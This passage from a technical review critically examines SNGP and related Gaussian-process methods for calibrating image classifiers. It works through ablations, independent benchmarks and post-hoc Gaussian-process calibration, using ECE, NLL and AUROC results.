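The proof takes p_in as given. For an ordinary test image, q is close to 1 and the formula returns the network's forecast, however badly calibrated. A network whose predictions at 95% confidence are right 85% of the time would remain overconfident under the optimal rule. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a lower ECE on test images from the training distribution, the quantity most calibration studies measure.

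The argument for a uniform forecast also applies only loosely to corrupted images, because their labels are unchanged by the corruption and are not adversarial. The plain network of Liu and colleagues (2022) classified 79% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly. A uniform forecast on those images would have a confidence of 10% and be badly underconfident.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the uniform forecast is conservative and may be unsuitable when an outside class resembles a known one, as a pickup truck resembles a truck. In their discussion, they recommend using distance from the decision boundary to find ambiguous images when the test data resemble the training data, and distance from the training data when a shift is likely and the worst case matters.

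### Distance awareness and spectral normalization

To use the formula, a model needs some estimate of q. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if a measure of its uncertainty rises with the average distance between the input and the training data. This definition is a little loose, because a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel is supposed to exemplify it but does not strictly meet it. Suppose the training data form two equal clusters on a line, at −5 and 5. The average distance to the data is 5 both at the empty midpoint and at the centre of either cluster, but the Gaussian process is rightly much more uncertain at the midpoint.

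SNGP aims at distance awareness in two steps. A Gaussian process layer responds to distance between features, and a constraint on the network makes distance between features reflect distance between inputs. The constraint is a two-sided Lipschitz condition,

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′),

with L₁ greater than zero. The lower bound rules out collapse. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features.

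Residual blocks make this condition easier to satisfy. Suppose a block computes v + r(v), where r never stretches a distance by more than a factor α. By the triangle inequality, the block multiplies any distance by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. With α = 0.5, two points 10 apart end up between 5 and 15 apart after one block, and between 0.0024 and about 1,300 apart after twelve. The theorem therefore rules out exact collapse, but the points can still end up almost identical.

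SNGP uses spectral normalization to keep α small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After every gradient step, SNGP estimates this norm by multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. If the estimate exceeds a bound c, SNGP scales the matrix down so that the estimated norm equals c. The remaining steps are the random features, the Laplace approximation and the mean-field formula.

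The experiments depart from the theorem in several ways:

- The theorem needs α to be below 1, but Liu and colleagues used c = 6 for their image networks because tighter bounds on convolutional layers hurt accuracy. With α = 1 a block could already compute r(v) = −v, which sends every input to zero.
- They note that the usual estimate controls the true norm of a convolution imprecisely, so the nominal bound of 6 may not be the real one.
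- The theorem assumes inputs and features of equal dimension. An image network reduces thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features, so it has to discard some differences.
- SNGP does not normalise the batch normalisation layers, which also rescale signals. In trained ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) found that these layers could stretch a signal by a factor of up to about 12.

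Pixel distance also measures difference in meaning poorly, as the shifted cat photograph showed. Liu and colleagues (2022) prove that a bound on pixel distance still implies a bound on a more meaningful distance, but the constants become looser as the two distances diverge. They write that strict preservation of distance is impossible and probably undesirable, and in 2020 they suggested that spectral normalization might work through some other mechanism.

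### Where normalization does matter: two moons

In two dimensions the method behaves as intended. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer residual network on 500 points from each of two classes. They used the two moons and a pair of elongated ovals, and placed a third group of points elsewhere as unfamiliar data. They compared the following models:

- An exact Gaussian process on the two raw inputs was uncertain everywhere except near the training data.
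- Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were uncertain near the boundary between the classes and confident about the unfamiliar points.
- A Gaussian process layer on an unconstrained network still followed the boundary closely.
- The full SNGP model resembled the exact Gaussian process.

Spectral normalization with an ordinary last layer improved the features but left high confidence far from the data. Both parts were necessary here.

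This network fits the theorem better than an image classifier does, because its first layer expands two numbers to 128 and later layers can keep all the information. In the main figure of the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues plotted the variance of the logits for the Gaussian process models and a measure based on the predicted probability for the others. An appendix shows the probability for every model, and the SNGP surface follows the decision boundary more strongly there than in the main figure. The appendix plots are more relevant to calibration, which concerns the predicted probability.

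### DUE: inducing points on constrained features

Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) in 2021 as a revision of GPDNN, the hybrid of Bradshaw and colleagues. DUE keeps the inducing points but, instead of reducing the features to 25, places the Gaussian process on all 640 features of a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many filters per layer. It applies spectral normalization to both the convolutions and the batch normalization. Unlike GPDNN, it can train a deep network from random weights. On CIFAR-10, it needed only ten inducing points and ran 3% slower than a softmax network.

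Its main experiment on images measured how well a model trained on CIFAR-10 separates CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the model assigns higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen house-number image than to a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Output layer | AUROC, constrained | Accuracy, constrained | AUROC, unconstrained | Accuracy, unconstrained |
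|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVDKL | 0.959 | 95.7% | 0.498 | 93.6% |
| GPDNN | 0.958 | 95.6% | 0.876 | 93.7% |

The constrained models in the table are good detectors and the unconstrained ones are useless, but the two groups also differ in architecture. The constrained models are Wide ResNets with spectral normalization, while the unconstrained ones are VGG-19 networks, an older design without residual connections. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of normalization from that of architecture. Liu and colleagues later put a Gaussian process layer on a Wide ResNet without spectral normalization and got an AUROC of 0.964 on the same pair of datasets. Their layer uses random features instead of inducing points, but the result suggests that the architecture explains much of the gap. The table also has no ECE or NLL, so it is not direct evidence about calibration.

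The DUE paper also criticises SNGP's random features. The cosine functions do not fade with distance, so a training image in one place informs the weights that determine predictions everywhere. With enough data, the variance shrinks towards zero even in regions without any. In a one-dimensional regression problem, SNGP's uncertainty in an empty region was high after 1,000 training points but almost zero after a million. DUE gave similar uncertainty with both dataset sizes. In the toy test of Liu and colleagues (2022), the inducing-point model failed to return to the prior, so each group's small example favours its own approximation. Liu and colleagues add that methods like DUE need too much computation for as many classes as ImageNet has.

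DDU, a simpler approach, keeps the softmax layer. According to *probly*, it applies spectral normalization to a residual network and, after training, fits a Gaussian density to the features of each class. A low density marks an image as unfamiliar, while softmax entropy measures ambiguity between classes. Valdenegro-Toro groups DUQ and DDU as methods that need only one network and no sampling. DDU's density does not change the softmax probabilities, so it does not correct their calibration.

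### The ablation on photographs

The 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues contains the most useful test, because it switches the two parts of SNGP on and off separately. A plain network has neither part, and two partial versions have either spectral normalization or a Gaussian process layer. All four models, and the ensembles, use the same Wide ResNet with 28 layers on CIFAR. The results are averages over ten training runs. The corrupted test images cover 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and pixelation, at five strengths. ECE uses 15 bins. On CIFAR-100 the results were:

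| Model | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, clean | NLL, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 80.4% | 0.107 | 0.258 | 0.941 | 2.663 |
| Spectral normalization only | 80.5% | 0.111 | 0.268 | 0.951 | 2.727 |
| GP layer only | 80.3% | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.767 | 1.918 |
| Both (SNGP) | 80.3% | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.761 | 1.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.2% | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.762 | 2.198 |
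| Deep ensemble of ten | 82.5% | 0.041 | 0.146 | 0.674 | 2.078 |

The Gaussian process layer cut ECE by about two thirds on clean images and by more than three quarters on corrupted ones. Spectral normalization changed clean ECE by 0.004 in either direction, about the same as the spread between runs. The four single models differed in accuracy by at most 0.2 points on clean images and 0.3 on corrupted ones, so the drop in NLL must come from better probabilities.

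The deep ensemble had the lowest clean NLL because it was two points more accurate. On corrupted images, the single network with a Gaussian process layer had the lower NLL, even though the ensemble was 2.3 points more accurate. In the 2020 paper, SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.9 for the plain network, 27 for dropout and 38 for the ensemble.

The other two image datasets follow the same pattern, with some differences. The ImageNet models are 50-layer ResNets.

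| Model | CIFAR-10 ECE, clean | CIFAR-10 ECE, corrupted | ImageNet ECE, clean | ImageNet ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.032 | 0.103 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| GP layer only | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.049 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.017 | 0.047 |

On ImageNet, the four single models had clean accuracies between 76.0% and 76.4%. Their NLL also hardly differed, at 0.93 for SNGP and 0.939 for the plain network, so the improvement in clean ECE came with very little improvement in a proper scoring rule. Spectral normalization on its own more than doubled the clean ECE and lowered the corrupted ECE. A general drop in confidence would produce this pattern, because it would make a network underconfident on clean images while correcting its overconfidence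 on corrupted ones. This is only a likely explanation, because the tables do not show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

Normalization added little even to the detection of unfamiliar images, which Liu and colleagues introduced it to improve. After training on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.799 with the plain network, 0.835 with the Gaussian process layer and 0.846 with both the layer and normalization, with a spread between runs of about 0.02. After training on CIFAR-10, normalization slightly lowered the AUROC, from 0.964 to 0.960.

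The results differed on non-image tasks. On a language task that sorts users' requests by intent, the Gaussian process layer alone raised ECE from 0.024 to 0.075, while the layer and normalization together lowered it to 0.014. In identifying bacteria from DNA, normalization alone cut ECE from 0.049 to 0.025, while the Gaussian process layer alone cut it only to 0.041. The DNA network has no residual blocks, so the distance theorem does not apply to it, and normalization probably helped as ordinary regularization.

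### A different result in 2020

The conference version of the SNGP paper contains the same ablation with the same network, but there the two parts needed each other. The table compares the ECE values on CIFAR-100 from the two papers:

| Model | Clean, 2020 | Clean, 2022 | Corrupted, 2020 | Corrupted, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.085 | 0.107 | 0.239 | 0.258 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.098 | 0.111 | 0.272 | 0.268 |
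| GP layer only | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.166 | 0.059 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.060 |

In the 2020 tables, the Gaussian process layer alone removed only a quarter of the calibration error on clean images. On CIFAR-10 it made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.029 against 0.023 for the plain network on clean images, and 0.175 against 0.153 on corrupted ones. These results support keeping the normalization, whereas the 2022 tables support dropping it.

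Several settings changed between the two papers. In 2020, Liu and colleagues averaged the softmax over ten random draws of the logits, and in 2022 they used the mean-field formula, which gives similar results. The 2020 paper does not list the kernel's amplitude among the settings of the Gaussian process layer, whereas the 2022 paper fits it separately for each task. The model with only a Gaussian process layer changed most between the papers, which is consistent with an effect of the amplitude, but no experiment isolates this change.

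### Combining SNGP with ensembles and augmentation

Liu and colleagues also averaged ten SNGP models. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this lowered ECE from 0.099 to 0.042. On ImageNet, it raised clean ECE from 0.013 to 0.039, worse than the plain network's 0.032, although accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.1% and NLL fell from 0.93 to 0.851. This is probably because averaging models that disagree lowers confidence while raising accuracy, which makes the average underconfident if its members are well calibrated. A fitted temperature below one could correct this.

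Dropout had a similar effect on CIFAR-100, where adding it to SNGP raised clean ECE from 0.030 to 0.128 and corrupted ECE from 0.060 to 0.116. These results are inconsistent with Liu and colleagues' statement that combining SNGP with dropout or ensembles improves all metrics over a single model, at least for dropout.

Better data augmentation left less calibration error for SNGP to remove. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, lowered the plain network's corrupted ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.153 to 0.035, and adding SNGP lowered it to 0.026. SNGP helped more on CIFAR-100, where it reduced corrupted ECE with AugMix from 0.131 to 0.064. AugMix also raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 55% to 66%, a much larger gain than any output layer produced.

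### The amplitude and the missing temperature

The main doubt about these results concerns the kernel's amplitude, which acts much like a temperature. Liu and colleagues fitted it to held-out images, almost exactly as one fits a temperature.

The resemblance to temperature scaling is even closer for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. To save computation with many classes, Liu and colleagues used one variance for all classes of an image, so the formula divides all of that image's logits by the same number. SNGP's output is therefore that of a network with a separate temperature for each image, and the amplitude sets the general level of those temperatures.

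The fitted amplitudes also behave like temperatures. With AugMix, which reduces overconfidence, the amplitude fell from 20 to 7.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.5 to 1 on CIFAR-100.

The papers' tables compare SNGP with the plain network, dropout and the deep ensemble on NLL and ECE. SNGP's amplitude was fitted to held-out NLL, but the other models have no amplitude, and the tables include no version of them with a fitted temperature. Neither paper reports a Brier score, which would have been a useful further check.

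On clean images, temperature scaling could plausibly explain the whole gain in calibration. SNGP reached an ECE of 0.030 on CIFAR-100, while Guo and colleagues lowered the ECE of a much worse network to 0.013 with a single temperature.

A single temperature explains the results on corrupted images less well. If all of the plain network's calibration error on CIFAR-100 is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.91 on clean images and 0.81 on corrupted ones. If each average is treated as a single two-class prediction, a temperature of about 1.65 would lower the clean confidence to 0.80, matching the accuracy, but would lower the corrupted confidence only to about 0.71, against an accuracy of 0.55. The remaining gap of about 0.16 is well above SNGP's calibration error of 0.060. This estimate is rough, because confidences vary from image to image and there are 100 classes, but it suggests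 that the Gaussian process layer improves calibration on corrupted images in a way that a single temperature cannot.

Liu and colleagues found that the amplitude has little effect on the detection of unfamiliar images, since multiplying every variance by a constant does not change which images are most uncertain. The rise in AUROC from 0.946 to 0.964 for detecting house numbers with a network trained on CIFAR-10 must therefore come mostly from another property of the layer. The gain was small when the unfamiliar images resembled the training set. A network trained on CIFAR-100 detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.795 without the Gaussian process layer and 0.797 with it.

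The ablation does not show whether that property is the variance, because the mean logits also shrink towards zero far from the training data. Separating the two effects would require a model that keeps the Gaussian process layer but has its variance set to zero and a temperature fitted to its mean logits.

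## Independent benchmarks and tests under distribution shift

Liu and colleagues invented SNGP and also ran the experiments that favour it most. Since 2022, other groups have compared it with plain networks, last-layer Laplace approximations and deep ensembles. Their results are less favourable to SNGP, but most of these groups measured something other than ECE.

### Does uncertainty follow the errors?

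*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) compared six methods that run a network with fixed weights once per image. SNGP, DUQ and DDU constrain the distances between features. The other three push the features to retain information about the image. MIR, an earlier method by Postels, makes the network reconstruct its input, DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart, and PostNet learns a probability density over the features of each class. The baselines were the entropy of an ordinary softmax, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble.

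Most of these methods output an uncertainty score that is not a probability, so ECE does not apply to them. Postels and colleagues therefore use "calibration" to mean how well uncertainty tracks performance, and measure it in two ways. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a random right one. For the second, rAULC, they sort the images from least to most uncertain and, at every cut-off, divide the accuracy up to that point by the overall accuracy. The average of these ratios, minus one, is the lift, and rAULC is this lift divided by the lift of a perfect ordering.

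Suppose a network classifies three of four images correctly, and the wrong prediction comes third when they are sorted from most to least certain. The accuracies up to each position are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75. Dividing by the overall accuracy of 0.75 gives 1.33, 1.33, 0.89 and 1, which average 1.139, so the lift is 0.139. A perfect ordering would have a lift of 0.25, so rAULC is 0.139 / 0.25 = 0.56. AUROC is 0.67, because the wrong prediction is more uncertain than two of the three correct ones.

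Neither measure depends on the size of the confidence values. A network that is 99% confident whenever it is right and 98% confident whenever it is wrong has a perfect AUROC, but if its accuracy is 60%, its ECE is about 0.39. A network whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. This second network is calibrated but fails the criterion of Postels and colleagues, so the criterion is not quite a relaxation of calibrated probabilities, as they describe it.

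The image classification experiments used a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with each method's regularization strength chosen by its loss on validation images and results averaged over five runs. The two measures were computed over clean test images and test images with corruptions of all strengths.

| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 rAULC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 rAULC |
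|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | failed to train | failed to train |

SNGP was the best single-pass method and the only one that beat the plain softmax on all four measures. Its AUROC gain over the plain network was three quarters of the ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10, but only two fifths on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 networks were weak, with about 61% clean accuracy, compared with 80% for Liu and colleagues' Wide ResNet.

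DDU did much worse than the plain network, although its feature density is good at detecting unfamiliar images. Postels and colleagues explain that feature density reflects much that is unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. An unusual photograph of a cat may lie in a sparse region of feature space and still be easy to recognize as a cat. SNGP avoids this problem because it takes its uncertainty from its predictions.

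Liu and colleagues reported SNGP's ECE on corrupted CIFAR images in 2020. Postels and colleagues later presented their study as the first to examine single-pass methods under distribution shift, which is wrong for SNGP.

### Driving scenes

The same study then applied the Gaussian process layer to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. The layer was easy to adapt because it turns the feature vector at each image position into class logits, using the same kernel parameters at every position.

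One test used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, with artificial corruptions. The other used scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, with the training scenes set at midday. For the test scenes, Postels and colleagues lowered the sun step by step to five degrees below the horizon and increased the rain in four steps.

| Method | Cityscapes AUROC | Cityscapes rAULC | CARLA AUROC | CARLA rAULC |
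|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

On corrupted street photographs, SNGP was about level with the ensemble and somewhat better than the plain network. In the simulator, where dusk and rain caused the shift, no method beat the plain network. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat the softmax entropy there too, but their own figures put it 0.001 and 0.005 behind. These differences are so small that the layer probably had no effect there. Monte Carlo dropout was best on the corrupted photographs but worse than the plain network in the simulator, so results on artificial corruptions don't necessarily predict results on more natural shifts.

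### A tighter constraint did not reliably help

If SNGP and related methods work by preserving distances, constraining the network more strongly should improve their uncertainty estimates, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training networks at several regularization strengths and rotating the test digits by up to 180 degrees. The correlation between regularization strength and rAULC was 0.76 for MIR, 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. The signs for SNGP and DDU are hard to interpret because a smaller parameter means a stronger constraint in those two methods, and it is unclear from the paper whether the coefficients account for this.

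They conclude that regularizing distances does not correlate strongly with uncertainty quality, and suspect that pixel distance is not meaningful for images. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim because it used a small fully connected network with three hidden layers, whereas the theory behind spectral normalization concerns residual networks. Also, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so some of the "errors" at the largest rotations are reasonable answers. The conclusion is more convincing together with the 2022 ablation by Liu and colleagues, in which spectral normalization hardly changed ECE on photographs.

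### A tuned comparison, and a pretrained transformer

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) compares SNGP with a last-layer Laplace approximation and with heteroscedastic classifiers, in which the network also predicts a variance for each logit. It comes from a Tübingen group that includes Philipp Hennig, one of the three people who proved the theorem on Bayesian last layers. The group tuned every method with a ten-step automatic search and averaged five runs, which makes this the most careful outside comparison, though it doesn't include temperature scaling or deep ensembles.

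The group's main interest was the function that turns logits into probabilities. Instead of the exponential in the softmax, they used either a sigmoid or the cumulative Gaussian curve Φ:

pₖ = Φ(zₖ) / Σⱼ Φ(zⱼ).

The average of the normal CDF Φ over a Gaussian logit is exactly Φ(mean / √(1 + variance)), so the only remaining approximation is in dividing by the sum over classes. These versions were trained with a separate binary loss for each class. The table gives the test negative log-likelihood (NLL) for a Wide ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 and a small pretrained Vision Transformer on ImageNet.

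| Data and network | Output function | Last-layer Laplace | Heteroscedastic | GP layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Softmax | 0.922 | 0.985 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Cumulative Gaussian | 0.888 | 0.946 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Sigmoid | 0.942 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet, transformer | Softmax | 0.820 | 0.871 | 0.867 |
| ImageNet, transformer | Cumulative Gaussian | 0.796 | 0.791 | 0.770 |
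| ImageNet, transformer | Sigmoid | 0.795 | 0.882 | 0.812 |

With a softmax, the Gaussian process layer was worse than the Laplace approximation on both datasets. It also took more work, since a Laplace approximation can be added to any trained network without retraining. With the cumulative Gaussian on the transformer, the order reversed. The Gaussian process layer had the lowest NLL in the table's ImageNet rows, 0.770 against 0.796 for Laplace. Both models had an accuracy of 80.7%, so the gain must come from better probabilities. This is the most favourable independent result for a Gaussian process layer on a pretrained network, although the network is not convolutional.

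The Laplace approximation also had the two lowest ECEs on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet, 0.010 with the sigmoid and 0.011 with the cumulative Gaussian. This ranking is less fair than the NLL ranking because the group used ECE to choose the Laplace settings.

One variant in the paper's appendix bears on whether SNGP's variance matters at all. The exponential has a closed-form average too, and gives

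pₖ = exp(mₖ + vₖ/2) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ + vⱼ/2),

where mₖ and vₖ are the mean and variance of the logit for class k. The group's SNGP uses the same variance for every class, so exp(v/2) cancels and only the softmax of the mean logits remains. This amounts to a Gaussian process layer with its variance switched off. On ImageNet with the ResNet, the variant reached an NLL of 0.866, compared with 0.937 for a plain softmax network, but its ECE was 0.058. Liu and colleagues had obtained an ECE of 0.013 with the full method and the same architecture.

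The comparison suggests that the variance, or the tuning of its size, is what improves calibration, while the mean may improve the predictions in other ways. It is not conclusive, because the variant was trained with an extra penalty and started from a pretrained network. The table also does not show whether the variant was overconfident or underconfident. If it was underconfident, adding variance would have made its calibration worse.

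### The probly benchmark

The benchmark that came with the library *probly* in November 2026 covers more than twenty uncertainty methods, including temperature scaling. It used an 18-layer ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and a pretrained 50-layer ResNet tuned for 20 more epochs on ImageNet, with three runs each. The developers took the settings for most methods from the original papers.

The benchmark's first task is selective prediction, in which a classifier may decline to answer on its most uncertain images. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates. The second task is detecting unfamiliar images, again scored by AUROC. In the table, the unfamiliar images are textures and photographs of plants and animals for ImageNet, and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes for CIFAR-10. The benchmark does not rank methods by calibration error.

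| Method | ImageNet, selective prediction | ImageNet, unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, selective prediction | CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.919 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.916 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.884 |

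SNGP ranked last of these five in every column and in the tests with unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes. On ImageNet, it ranked 21st of 24 methods at selective prediction.

These scores are a poor measure of calibration. Temperature scaling leaves every predicted class unchanged, yet it lowered the selective prediction score on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914. It can only have done so by changing the order in which the classifier rejected images, so a method can lower ECE and still score worse on this benchmark.

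There are also signs that SNGP did not train well here. In a third task, active learning, a model starts with few labels and repeatedly chooses which examples to label next. The developers score it by its accuracy averaged over this process. On CIFAR-10 SNGP averaged 73.9%, below the 79.4% of a plain network that received randomly chosen images. On a table of measurements of handwritten letters SNGP averaged under 30%, compared with 93.4% for the plain network with random examples. A gap of more than 60 points suggests that training failed, rather than that the uncertainty estimates were weak. The letters experiment used a small fully connected network, so its result may not carry over to the ResNets, but it makes the low ImageNet scores weaker evidence against the method itself.

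### Does SNGP match a deep ensemble?

In their survey of July 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg write that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar images, with close to the computation of a single network. The only experiments they cite for this are those of Liu and colleagues (2022).

That paper broadly supports them on ECE, although SNGP was slightly worse than the ensemble on CIFAR-10. The claim is weaker for NLL, because the ensemble did clearly better on clean CIFAR-100 images.

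The comparison also favoured SNGP, because only SNGP had an amplitude fitted to held-out images. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work showing that comparisons with ensembles can mislead unless every method is first calibrated on held-out data, but they do not apply this point to SNGP.

Independent comparisons of SNGP with ensembles have had mixed results. In a 2022 study by Postels and colleagues, the ensemble was better than SNGP at ranking its predictions by how likely they were to be wrong on both corrupted CIFAR datasets, but the two were nearly tied on driving scenes. In the *probly* benchmark, the ensemble did better in every comparison. Gillis and Trappenberg cite the 2022 study only as a caution about other single-pass methods, although it also tested SNGP.

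### Label noise and five kinds of ImageNet test

The fullest measurements of ECE under shift are in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021), but they are not independent because the team included Liu and other inventors of SNGP. The paper extends SNGP to HetSNGP, which also models noise in the labels. ImageNet has about 100 dog breeds that human labellers often confuse, and a Gaussian process that measures distance from the data cannot represent this confusion.

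HetSNGP draws the logits in two steps. The Gaussian process gives a vector f(x) with one value per class, and the model then adds noise whose covariance depends on the image:

u = f(x) + ε, with ε having covariance Σ(x) = V(x)V(x)ᵀ + D(x).

With 1,000 classes, Σ(x) has a million entries, so V(x) has only a few columns and D(x) is diagonal. The off-diagonal entries of Σ(x) let the noise for two similar breeds be correlated. The prediction averages softmax(u/τ) over random draws of u, where τ is a temperature. Fortuin and colleagues tried simpler ways of combining the two kinds of uncertainty, but in those the label-noise part learned to account for nearly all of the uncertainty.

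They tested four models on ordinary ImageNet images and on four shifted versions. ImageNet-V2 is the newly collected test set, ImageNet-C contains artificially corrupted images, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier network misclassified. The table gives ECE, averaged over ten runs.

| Test images | Accuracy of the plain network | Plain network | Label noise only | SNGP | HetSNGP |
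|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.8% | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.080 |
| ImageNet-C | 41.9% | 0.096 | 0.111 | 0.046 | 0.085 |
| ImageNet-R | 22.9% | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.6% | 0.421 | 0.436 | 0.356 | 0.401 |

SNGP had the lowest ECE on all five test sets. Its advantage over the plain network grew as the images became harder, from 0.019 on ordinary images to 0.065 on ImageNet-A, but shrank as a share of the plain network's error, from more than half to about 15%. On ImageNet-A, SNGP classified only 0.7% of the images correctly, while its average confidence was roughly 36%, compared with about 43% for the plain network. The layer helps under severe shift, but the classifier remains badly calibrated.

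Adding a model of label noise to SNGP undid most of its gain in ECE. On ordinary images, HetSNGP raised SNGP's accuracy from 75.7% to 76.9% and lowered its NLL from 0.947 to 0.927, but ECE went back up to 0.033. HetSNGP was still the better model there by NLL, which is a proper scoring rule, and refitting τ after training might have recovered part of the lost calibration. On CIFAR-100, HetSNGP's NLL was also worse, at 0.856 against 0.762 for SNGP.

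Fortuin and colleagues also report how well models trained on CIFAR-100 recognise CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. All four models had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51, which is about chance level. Liu and colleagues reported about 0.80 for the same two datasets, with and without a Gaussian process layer. The two teams share members, so a difference this large probably reflects how they computed the score, and the two papers' figures should not be compared.

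### Why the studies disagree

The studies gave SNGP very different amounts of tuning. Liu and colleagues used a fitted amplitude of 20 for CIFAR-10, while the settings listed for the *probly* benchmark include a penalty of 1 on the output weights but no amplitude. Without an amplitude, and with the usual scaling of the random features, the variance of a logit can't exceed about 1. The mean-field formula turns that into a temperature of at most 1.18, so the layer can hardly lower confidence, even for an image unlike anything in the training set.

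Another result from the same benchmark fits this. One of its uncertainty measures is zero whenever all 100 draws of the logits agree on the most likely class. With this measure, SNGP's AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images dropped from 0.85 to 0.56, so the draws must nearly always have agreed, even on unfamiliar images.

The choice of metric matters just as much, because the amplitude changes ECE much more than it changes the ranking of the images. Postels and colleagues and *probly* score only the ranking, so they cannot detect or refute the largest effect that Liu and colleagues reported.

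The Gaussian process variance can only make predictions less confident, so it suits an overfitted network trained from scratch on CIFAR better than one pretrained with a modern recipe, which may already be underconfident.

Finally, the studies tested different degrees of shift. The Tübingen group measured NLL and ECE on clean images and used corrupted images only to test whether a model could distinguish them from clean ones. At the mildest corruption, the best AUROC on ImageNet was 0.64, but a good classifier need not be much less confident about a slightly blurred image. Their comparison therefore leaves out severe corruptions, where SNGP's reported advantage in ECE is largest.

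None of these studies uses ECE and NLL to compare SNGP with a fitted amplitude to a plain network with a fitted temperature on the same corrupted images. That experiment would require no new method and little computation beyond what the existing benchmarks used.

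## Gaussian processes used to correct a trained classifier

One can also fit a separate Gaussian process to a trained network's outputs on held-out labelled images, and use it to turn those outputs into corrected probabilities. Temperature scaling also uses held-out images, but it can only divide every logit by the same number, whereas a Gaussian process can learn a nonlinear correction.

A Gaussian process layer is fitted to the training labels, whereas a Gaussian process that corrects a trained classifier is fitted to held-out labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Ober and colleagues, the network classified every training image correctly but only 79% of the test images. The training images therefore give little evidence that the network is overconfident. A sample of 1,000 held-out images would contain about 210 mistakes, along with the network's confidence in each.

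### One curve for all classes

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, pass every logit through the same unknown function g and apply the softmax again:

pₖ = exp(g(zₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(g(zⱼ)).

The function g, which is applied to each logit, has a Gaussian process prior. Temperature scaling is the special case where g is the straight line g(z) = z/T. Suppose a two-class network is right 88% of the time when its logits are (2, 0), which matches its confidence, but only 95% of the time when they are (8, 0), where its confidence is 99.97%. A temperature of 2.72 corrects the confidence in the second case but lowers it to 68% in the first. A curve with g(0) = 0, g(2) = 2 and g(8) = 2.94 gives the correct confidence in both cases.

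With a curve, the corrected probabilities also depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The logits (2, 0) and (8, 6) give the same probabilities before the correction but usually different ones after it.

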